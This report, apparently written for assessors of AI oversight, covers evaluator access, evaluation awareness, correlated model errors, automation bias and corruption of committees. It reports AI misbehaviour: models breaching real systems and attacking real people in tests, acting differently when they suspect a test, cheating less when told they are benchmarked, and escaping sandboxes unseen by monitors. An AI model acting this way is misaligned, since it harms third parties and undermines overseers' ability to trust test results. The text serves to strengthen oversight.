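| AL2 | Also see some internal values and train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of its tests | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal states, and retrain it in any way | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

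The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but does not define it, and Charnock and colleagues offer these levels as a way to do so. They acknowledge that deeper access makes theft of a developer's secrets more likely, but they expect technical and legal safeguards to contain the risk.

Readers can easily mistake a developer's assurance for a second observation. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This statement has some value, because it could embarrass OpenAI if it was false and this was discovered. But METR's readers could not examine the internal results, so they should give the statement much less weight than a second set of tests.

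Outside evaluators also need enough time. Under the code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests and must rely on existing tools and public benchmarks. If several evaluators are this short of time, they are likely to use many of the same tests and miss the same dangers. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

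### Dangers before the model is finished

Even with full access to a finished model, evaluators can learn little about what it did during training or inside the company. This is why Apollo Research wanted evaluators to work inside developers. It has also argued for outside assessment of training runs, in which a third party studies a developer's confidential records and publishes only its conclusion. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. But it still favours outside specialists, arguing that detecting a scheming model takes skills that building a product does not, and that one team could serve several developers.

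The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggests a less intrusive option: testing whenever the risk is likely to have changed. This could be when a model in training outperforms the previous best model, when a developer connects it to new tools, or when outside researchers find new ways to draw out its abilities.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that preparing records for a second reader can reveal what the first search missed. Its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed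 a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing set in August only because they were collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Until August, anyone who relied on Anthropic's account would have counted three incidents, no matter how many organizations repeated it. METR's involvement led Anthropic to correct the count to four before METR had read the transcripts, because Anthropic had to go back to its records to prepare them. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside supplier, and the mistaken belief that those tests were cut off from the internet was a shared source of error.

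### When the model suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, all the testers who rely on its behaviour can draw the same wrong conclusion, however independent they are in other ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

Suppose 10 of every 100 dangerous models recognise all tests and behave well in them. Three testers each miss those 10, and each independently misses 5% of the other 90. One tester then misses 14.5% of dangerous models. The three together miss 10.01%, and a fourth tester of the same kind would leave the figure at about 10%. In the common-cause formula, β is about 0.69.

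Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 746 sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The models were asked to make this judgment, so the results don't show whether a model would consider unprompted whether it was being tested, or what it would do if it suspected a test.

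A figure from December 2026 comes closer to that. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 carried the figure the next day in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), but took it from AISI, so the two reports count as one source.

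The finding shows that AISI could almost never assume the model was unaware that it might be in a test. It does not show that the model was sure, that it behaved better because of its suspicion, or that it was hiding anything. It also does not show that the model could tell tests from real work, because that also depends on how often the model suspects a test during real work. If that rate were 90%, the suspicion would be almost no evidence of a test. At 5%, it would be a reliable signal, and the model could use it to behave well only in tests.

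According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states when it audited the model. Anthropic reported signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

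Experiments on the effect have produced mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and the model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

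*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found by contrast that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not. Ordinary tests may therefore have made these models look more dangerous than they are.

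*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are different things, so these results can all be true. The effect may also vary by model and by danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts, and that the rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. If awareness of being tested improves behaviour, tests would be least reliable for some of the worst dangers.

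An assessor should therefore give a failed test more weight than a passed one. Suppose safe models pass a test 99% of the time, and dangerous models that recognise the test pass it 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.1, while a failure divides them by ten. AISI's study of one of its own incidents, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports taking failures seriously. During a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The study advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model believed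 that nothing was real.

Evaluators with deep access can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects their results by altering the internal states linked to that awareness and rerunning the test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. An evaluator without such access can at least decline to give an opinion. One outside evaluator did so, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

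### Drawing a source map

A source map traces each overseer's belief back to the original observation. The assessor writes down one precise claim and asks each overseer how it knows. If the overseer relied on a document or another body, the assessor finds out where that source got the claim, and continues until reaching a person who observed the facts or an instrument that recorded them. Beliefs that trace back to the same observation count as one.

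Here is an invented map for the claim that a new model cannot break into the control systems of a power grid:

| Overseer | What it relies on | First observation |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | A summary from the safety team | Developer's tests in March |
| Regulator | The developer's risk report | Developer's tests in March |
| Legislative committee | An executive's testimony | Developer's tests in March |
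| Outside evaluator | Its own tests of a model that the developer supplied | Evaluator's tests in April |
| Newspaper | The evaluator's published summary | Evaluator's tests in April |

Five bodies agree, but their agreement rests on two observations. With the numbers used earlier, five separate confirmations would raise a 20% belief to 99.6%, while two raise it to 80%. Even 80% is too high if the March and April tests could both be wrong for the same reason. The assessor should therefore add a column for conditions that observations share, such as the same model version, public benchmarks or AI tool for reading the results, or a model that could recognise both tests. If one of these would have produced a pass in April whether or not the claim was true, the two observations count as one, and the belief falls to 50%.

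Some claims have no original observation behind them. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case looked for evidence that ordinary oversight of employees prevents severe harm, and found no original observation to support the claim.

The map also shows where a new source would help most. For the power grid example, the assessor could look for:

- **Records from training and internal use.** They show what the model did before anyone prepared a test for it, but the developer keeps them, so an outsider should choose which ones to read.
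- **Records of real use.** The Institute for Security and Technology recommends releasing models in stages and watching live data from them. Companies that use the model have logs of their own, which the developer cannot edit.
- **Evidence from people outside the developer.** A firm that suffers an intrusion can examine its own network. Employees who speak out can reveal facts that the official documents leave out.
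- **Government knowledge.** The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, accepts that outside assessors may help most in specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. An agency that defends real power grids could design tests that the developer would not think of.

Records of what a model did also have limits. AISI placed models in simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to restrict what they can reach, and had a monitor watch their actions without reading their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Overseers can also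 read a model's written reasoning, but this source is weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than AISI had expected.

If a separate source confirms only 60% of true claims and also confirms 30% of false ones, its confirmation still doubles the odds that a claim is true. Any number of repetitions by the original source would raise the odds less than that.

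The assessor should keep the map after the decision and record who relied on each observation. If a developer or evaluator withdraws a test result, somebody has to tell everyone whose belief depends on it. The Defense Intelligence Agency failed to do this with a report from a fabricator.

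## Checking whether the overseers rely on the same AI systems

Separate offices can overlook the same danger if they use the same AI model to read the evidence. Suppose a regulator, a legislative committee and a court's expert each review thousands of pages about an AI developer. Without AI, each misses 10% of the warnings in those pages, and one in ten of those misses has a common cause. By the common-cause formula, about 1.1% of the warnings get past all three.

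All three offices then start working from summaries written by the same model. The summaries leave out 3% of the warnings, and each office overlooks another 3% for its own reasons. Each office now misses only 6%, so each has reason to be pleased with the tool. But none of the offices sees the warnings that the summaries omit, so about 3% of warnings get past all three, nearly three times as many as before.

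A shared model can also make offices act alike when it ranks complaints, recommends decisions or drafts the reasons for them. Ranking mistakes are especially hard to notice because staff may never open the lowest-ranked files.

If the three offices used models with mostly unrelated omissions, so that β stayed at 0.1, only about 0.6% of warnings would get past all of them. An assessor therefore needs to know which models the offices use and whether different models make different mistakes.

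### Which products officials use

The US Senate allows its staff to use three AI chat tools for official work: OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Chat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. It bars agents that can open internal drives or email on their own, as Alex Chen (2026) reports in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*. Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models for Copilot, so the three products may not run on three separate models. Staff who work on laws about these companies may also be using the companies' products for that work.

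US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Some agencies use AI to write regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that this could make their decisions harder to explain and defend.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that some American courts have used for years to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider its scores if they received written warnings about its limits and did not let a score determine the sentence. The court could not check the method because the company kept it as a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly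 twice as often as others. COMPAS is much simpler than a language model, but any flaw in it can affect every judge who sees its scores.

These examples show which tools officials can use, but not how much the people who oversee AI developers depend on them. Official records may not show this either, because the US National Archives has told agencies that AI use for "personal convenience" is exempt from record-keeping rules, according to Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. An assessor will often have to ask the staff how much they rely on these tools.

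### Whether different models make different mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes of more than 350 models. For two large sets of multiple-choice questions, they took every pair of models and looked at the questions both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Pairs chose the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
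|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, their errors were again correlated. After allowing for other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the first set of questions and 2 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Harder questions made the models only slightly more alike, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

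Company names are an unreliable guide to whether two overseers use different AI systems. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

To see the effect of such correlations, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been weak. Still, if 20 agencies used models to choose which complaints to investigate, they could all pass over some of the same complaints.

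Kim and colleagues measured how often models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a report contains a serious warning, has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. For such questions, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent the judgments of nine models from seven developers were. The models mostly judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. In the main set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong on 51. They all gave the same answer on 319, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.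 Panels of people were equivalent to about twice as many independent opinions as the models, but this estimate treats people as interchangeable strangers, and colleagues who discuss their work might be less independent.

Forecasts from different developers' models can be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

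Choosing models from different developers does help somewhat. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.68 when researchers asked one model repeatedly, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. How much this protects an overseer depends also on how accurate the models are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with correlation ρ between their errors:

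P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two equally accurate models, it gives:

| Error rate of each model | Correlation of their errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Here, making both models somewhat more accurate helps more than making them somewhat less alike. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from pairing models from different families, in a study of 15 openly available models. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, this pairing cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

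Adding many more models may not remove every shared error. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a mathematics test. All of them failed on 17 of the 330 questions (5.2%), about twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. An assessor who measures only pairs of tools may underestimate how often every tool fails at once.

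Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who could recognise the correct answer would nearly always have found it among the models' answers. An office that follows up every disagreement between its tools would therefore catch errors that a majority vote misses.

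Most of these tests used short questions with known answers, and many used models that are no longer current. The results don't give a value of β for officials reading a safety report. But they are a good reason to keep offices that use different models in the same common-cause group, with a somewhat lower β, until someone has tested the tools on the actual work.

### How people review automated advice

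An official who checks a model's advice against the evidence can catch its mistakes before they spread. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. It leads people to miss problems the aid does not flag, and to follow its advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong.

A second reviewer may not help much. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared students working alone with two-person crews on simulated flight tasks. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to report, and to follow its directions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but not less likely to miss what the aid had missed. Officials have more time than pilots, but two officials who wait for the same alarm could both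 miss a problem that doesn't set it off.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group saw correct suggestions throughout, and the other saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Both groups received suggestions, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without them.

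Advice can also bring people's decisions closer together while improving them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including forecasting share prices and deciding how much money to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some, chosen at random, discussed the task with an AI model. The model tended to flatter them and offered 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted with the model ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

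Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the advice would push people further apart. The participants were not officials, and moving closer to the right answer is not a fault. But the experiment suggests that, as in the opening example, each person's judgment can realistically improve while people's judgments become more alike.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Spiro studied 179 questions on a forecasting website that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' errors, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. In finance, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites evidence that trading in hard-to-read companies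 became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with traders relying on similar models.

People and models may make the same mistakes even without consulting each other. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors from before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' errors, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. The comparison covered five subject areas, which is too few to be sure.

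An official who reads a developer's report and then has an AI read it may also mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this error mathematically.

A legal duty to review every recommendation cannot prevent these errors if nobody has time for the reviews. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

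### What override rates can show

An override rate is the share of automated recommendations that human reviewers reject. A rate near zero over thousands of cases may mean that reviewers are approving everything. The Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) reported that job centre staff could change the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. That alone doesn't prove that staff approved the categories without checking them, because they would also make few changes if the tool were accurate.

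Nor does a higher rate prove that reviewers are catching mistakes. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that a reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones overrides about 5% of all recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 5% of all recommendations at random has about the same override rate but catches only 5% of the errors.

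An agency can tell these reviewers apart by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many each reviewer rejects. The planted errors need to resemble the tool's real ones, or the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know when a test is under way. If two offices receive the same planted errors, an assessor can estimate their joint miss rate directly by counting the errors that both miss.

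### Whether AI could persuade overseers

So far, the errors in the advice have been accidental, but a developer or a misaligned model could also try to change officials' minds on purpose.

AI can already be very persuasive in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

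Slow, hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

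Neither study tested officials doing their jobs. Officials may know more about the subject, have colleagues who disagree and have to give written reasons, which could make them harder to persuade. They may also face longer and better-informed campaigns than those tested in any experiment. The results suggest that a slight slant in an everyday assistant is less worrying than direct conversations in which an AI argues a developer's case. A one-point shift would rarely change a decision, although the shifts wouldn't cancel out if every overseer used the same slanted assistant.

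### When overseers cannot judge the system

An official can only check advice they can understand. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that several safeguards could fail together if AI becomes far more capable than its overseers. Rost begins with three parts of accountability: transparency, which lets overseers see what an institution did and why; answerability, which makes it justify itself to them; and sanction, which lets them punish or replace it.

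These parts can work separately for a central bank. If the bank says little about its reasoning, legislators can still question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. If they were overseeing an AI system whose reasoning no human could follow, publishing that reasoning wouldn't help them. They could demand a justification but couldn't tell a good one from a bad one. They would struggle to know when to impose a sanction, and the system might find a way around it. All three parts depend on the ability to judge the system, so losing that ability would be a single cause of failure for all of them.

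Rost's main case is a hypothetical superintelligence with a formal role in government, but the argument is meant to apply wherever AI capabilities grow faster than people's means of understanding them. In the companion paper that discusses COMPAS, Rost rated six existing or proposed oversight arrangements on six criteria. Leaving out nuclear inspection, which served only as an analogy, the number of criteria rated as strained or failing was:

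| Arrangement | Criteria strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | 3 |
| FDA rules for medical AI | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The table, which runs from the least to the most capable AI, is weak evidence for the theory. Rost devised the criteria, made every rating alone, and directs an organisation that studies this problem. The arrangements for the most capable systems are also newer and have less legal force, which could explain their low ratings just as well. Rost acknowledges this, and notes that the pattern depends heavily on the voluntary commitments.

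The argument can still be right without those ratings. Its main weakness is that some limits take much less understanding to enforce than others. Rost concedes that a regulator can order a system shut down without knowing how it works, and that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges. A court can also fine a company for breaking a rule, because a judge who can't follow the model's reasoning can still follow the conduct of the company's human managers.

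These limits still depend on someone knowing when to use them and whether they are in place. Anthropic, for example, believed its hacking tests were cut off from the internet when they were not. But network traffic and computing power are easier to measure than a model's intentions. Even in the central bank example, legislators rely partly on inflation, which they can check without understanding the bank's models. Rost's argument is therefore most convincing for dangers that have no measurable sign until the harm is done.

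### How AI can help small agencies check more

Better tools could also reduce the gap in understanding that worries Rost. Caputo argues that AI can translate technical material, find the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions, and let courts, Congress and the public search large records cheaply. One US revision of a limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation. Overseers who cannot work through so much material often check whether the agency followed the right procedure, not whether its reasoning was sound.

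The benefit could be large for an understaffed agency. Suppose three agencies each receive 10,000 hours' worth of documents but have only 2,000 hours to read them. If each reads a random fifth, it misses 80% of the warnings, and 51% of the warnings are missed by all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A shared AI tool that finds 90% of the warnings would cut that 51% to 10%, even though the agencies would all miss the same ones. The shared tool increased the danger in the opening example because staff there were already finding 90% of the warnings unaided.

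If an agency uses a public AI model to summarize a company's documents, the company could exploit this, for instance by running the documents through the same model first and rewording any warning that appears in the summary. The agency can make this harder by keeping its prompts private and having staff read a random sample of the documents in full.

Caputo also proposes requiring agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An assessor could use these files to see which agencies share a model. Under the proposal, significantly changing a model would trigger a new legal process, and courts would defer more to agencies that had properly audited their tools. Caputo also notes that the US government is cutting expert staff while it adopts AI. If agencies use the tools to replace the people who could check them, much of the benefit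 could disappear.

### Questions to ask about tools and advice

1. **Which model and version does each office use, and for which steps?** Two products may run on the same model. Tools that decide what staff read deserve as much attention as tools that recommend decisions.
2. **Does an overseer use a developer's model to judge that developer?** Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges sometimes gave too much credit to others from the same company. A model from elsewhere is a better choice, though it may share some of the same errors.
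3. **Do staff record their own view before they see the advice?** *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that this can preserve a separate signal, while early advice can supply knowledge that a person lacks. An office can get some of both by letting staff revise their first view and keeping both versions.
4. **Do the tools contradict themselves in the same way?** Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving two models a claim and its opposite, in separate questions. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and nobody needs to know the right answer to see it. The test cannot detect cases where both models consistently believe the false statement.
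5. **How many planted errors do reviewers catch?** The answer is more useful than the override rate, especially if several offices review the same errors.
6. **Could the office work without the tool?** Staff can review a few cases unaided each month. If they no longer can, they probably cannot check the tool's advice either.
7. **Which limits would still work if nobody understood the model?** The assessor should look for someone who can cut off its network access or computing power, and ask when they last tested that they could.

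## Checking for bribery, threats and political control

Someone who wants a dangerous system released can choose which overseers to bribe or threaten, and has no reason to spend money on one who would have approved the system anyway. This differs from a shared AI tool leaving out a warning, where nobody chooses which overseers will miss it.

If three parallel checks each miss 10% of dangers independently, an accidental danger gets past all three once in a thousand cases. An opponent doesn't have to rely on chance, because it can bribe or pressure whichever bodies object. If the checks form a chain, the opponent's task is easier because it only has to corrupt the weakest one. For deliberate attacks, an assessor should therefore estimate the least money or pressure a successful attack would need, as well as the miss rate.

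### What it costs to corrupt a committee

Suppose five committee members would sell their votes for $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $9 million. If a decision needs k of n votes, an attacker has to bribe the k cheapest members to pass it, or the n − k + 1 cheapest to block it, since the remaining k − 1 votes are too few.

| Votes needed for a decision | Price of getting the decision | Price of preventing it |
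|---|---|---|
| One of five | $1 million | $20 million |
| Three of five | $6 million | $6 million |
| All five | $20 million | $1 million |

The same voting rule can therefore be strong against one attack and weak against another. If all five members must approve a release, a developer has to pay $20 million in bribes to get a dangerous model released. But if all five must agree to shut a model down, the developer can keep it running by buying one veto for $1 million. The committee is hardest to corrupt in the developer's favour if a release needs every vote and any one member can order a halt. But a rival company could then stop a safe model by bribing one member for $1 million.

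These prices are upper limits, because honest mistakes reduce the number of votes an attacker has to buy. If the two cheapest members already favour the release, a majority costs only $3 million.

Approaching more people also makes exposure more likely. If each member has a 20% chance of reporting an approach, independently of the others, the attempt stays secret 80% of the time with one member, 51% with three and 33% with five. Threats can take fewer resources than bribes, because the attacker has to pay for bribes that succeed but spends the most on a threat when it fails and has to be carried out. One credible threat might therefore work on all five members.

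Now suppose a minister can dismiss all five members and appoint replacements, and would do so for an $8 million bribe. A unanimous approval then costs $8 million instead of $20 million, and the attacker has to approach one person instead of five. Adding more members under the same minister would not raise the price.

### Whether a second signature helps

Banks often require two employees to approve the same transaction, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely point out that a dishonest cashier in such a bank needs help from someone else. If two officials would each independently agree to a corrupt deal 25% of the time, both would agree about 6% of the time.

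Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the rule on 192 participants in Munich. One player could offer an official a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders. The same players met for ten rounds.

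In some groups two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed they could chat online for a minute. If they disagreed after that, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
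| Two officials sharing the bribe | 42% |

Deciding together must have changed how people behaved. If the two officials had behaved like single officials, the rate would have been no higher than 25%, even if they had always made the same choice. Schickora concluded that pairs were better at seeing that returning favours would earn them more over ten rounds. Pairs were more likely than single officials to go along with large bribes, but not with small ones.

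The chat may not be the reason. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) compared pairs that could communicate with pairs that couldn't and found that communication had no significant effect on the bribe-takers. The rule also worked differently for bribe-givers. When two people had to agree before offering a bribe, it made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds.

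Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied a simpler kind of joint dishonesty. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw the report, rolled another die in private and also reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time. The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5% of their rounds, while people who played both roles alone reported them in 55%.

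Lying by A seemed to encourage lying by B. Five of the 20 A players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15 B players. If the partners' behaviour had been independent, about 2.5 pairs, rather than five, would have combined an A who always reported a six with a B who always reported a match. When B received a fixed €1, reported matches fell to about 42%. Fixing A's pay instead had nearly the same effect, although only B could complete the match.

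Later studies support the finding that partners influence each other, but suggest the amount of lying varies widely. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that Wouda and colleagues repeated the main experiment and found a similar but smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. In 32 versions of the dice game in which both partners gained from a match, players reported matches 52% of the time on average.

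Leib and colleagues also scored all the tasks on a common scale from 0% (honesty) to 100% (the most profitable lie). Groups averaged about 47% in laboratories but 13% in field settings. Groups lied less overall when their lies harmed third parties, but this difference did not appear when the group made one joint decision, as many committees do.

None of these players risked prison or a career, and Schickora's participants earned about €14 on average, so we can't estimate from these experiments how often officials would take bribes. The experiments do show that an assessor shouldn't estimate how often two officials would both be corrupt by squaring the rate for one. Weisel and Shalvi's results are also a reason to avoid paying both signatories more when they approve something. An agency could also choose the second signatory at random for each case and have both record their decisions before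 they talk.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

A field experiment with real public money provides stronger evidence about monitoring. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than the local government normally spent in a year.

Before construction began, officials in 283 villages learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other villages kept the usual audit chance of about 4%. Separately, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials explained their spending. Others received both invitations and anonymous comment forms, and someone read out a summary of the comments at the meetings.

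To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated the materials used. Surveyors checked prices with suppliers and asked villagers what wages they had received. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

Audits of community development projects in Indonesia reduced the share of spending that went missing from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. *Controlling Corruption* points out that the audits worked even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. An imperfect overseer can therefore still deter some theft. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, which made the findings harder to hide and exposed the officials to their neighbours' anger.

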